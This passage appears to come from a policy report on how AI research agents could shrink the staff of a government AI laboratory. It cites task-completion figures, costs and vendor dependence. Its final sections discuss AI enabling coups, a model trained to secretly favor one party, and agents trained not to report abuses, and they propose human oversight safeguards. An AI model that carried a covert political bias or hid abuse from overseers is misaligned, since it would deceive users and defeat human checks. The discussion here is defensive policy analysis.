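If AI can do much of the research, the laboratory might need far fewer experts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives the company's latest figures for its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

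*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. The laboratory would therefore still need most of the engineers who run its models for agencies.

Suppose tasks of two to four hours take up half of a researcher's week. If agents complete 46 percent of that work, they save 23 percent of the researcher's time, and 154 people could do the work of 200. OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents more highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team for three months in return for access to frontier agents. At that rate, 120 researchers with agents would be as good as 200 without them. The question was hypothetical, though. The respondents were also already experts at directing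 the agents, so a laboratory without such experts might gain less.

The agents would also be affordable. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day. At that rate, 200 researchers would use about $120 million worth in a year of 250 working days.

Deciding what to try is harder to automate than carrying it out. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that how much work a company gives to agents does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

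Someone also has to check the results. In October OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had undermined an argument. A similar mistake in a $2 billion training run would be expensive. A small team with thousands of agents would have many more results than it could read.

Anthropic's figures show the same trend as OpenAI's. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task only if it does most of the work from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. METR's outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times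 their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A government laboratory that Anthropic did not operate would presumably not see that evidence either.

### Who owns the agents

The AI companies own the best agents, which is the strongest reason to doubt that agents would free the laboratory from those companies. As The Rundown AI points out, a company that builds a frontier model can use it internally before releasing it, while an outside laboratory has to wait for the release.

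OpenAI's figures suggest that if a laboratory's agents had been seven months out of date in October, like those of March, they would have completed half as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks as the newest agents, and little more than a third as many of the longer ones.

The laboratory might not be able to use the newest agents even after their release. The AI companies' terms of service have generally forbidden customers to use their models to develop competing ones, and a frontier model developed at a government laboratory could easily count as a competitor. The department would need written permission, which the company could refuse to renew. Buying agents would therefore give the company great influence over the laboratory without giving the department any of the rights it would have under an operating contract.

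The laboratory could use its own models as agents instead. It would own their weights, and each model could help to train the next. But it would start with weaker agents than its rivals, who would also be using theirs to improve faster. So although agents can reduce the number of people needed to build a model as good as last year's, they will not necessarily help a newcomer catch up.

For many public purposes, last year's model would be enough. An agency that wants to search medical records or check old software for flaws may care more about control and secrecy than about the newest abilities. A laboratory willing to stay a year behind could probably manage with published weights, older agents and a team of good engineers, without an AI company to run it.

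### Fewer people to object

A laboratory that replaced most of its staff with agents would also lose people who might refuse an improper order or report it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought, argues that leaders who wanted to seize power have always needed many other people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. Smaller abuses are easier to imagine at the example laboratory, such as an official asking for a model that secretly favors one political party, or using the laboratory's chips to search for damaging information about a rival.

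Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. If 20 know, it is 18 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because real people influence one another.

A large staff does not help if few of them know what is happening. Sandia had thousands of employees when its managers used federal money to seek a new contract, and an inspection of consulting contracts by the Energy Department's Inspector General led to the investigation. The laboratory should therefore require several people to approve any change to what its models refuse to do, including at least one who works for an organization other than the operator.

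The agents could report abuses as well, but whoever controls their training could teach them not to. The department should set a minimum number of human researchers and let all of them read the records of what the agents do. If agents allowed 20 people to run the research, keeping 100 would mean paying 80 more people at $2 million each, or about $160 million a year, which is 1.6 percent of the budget.
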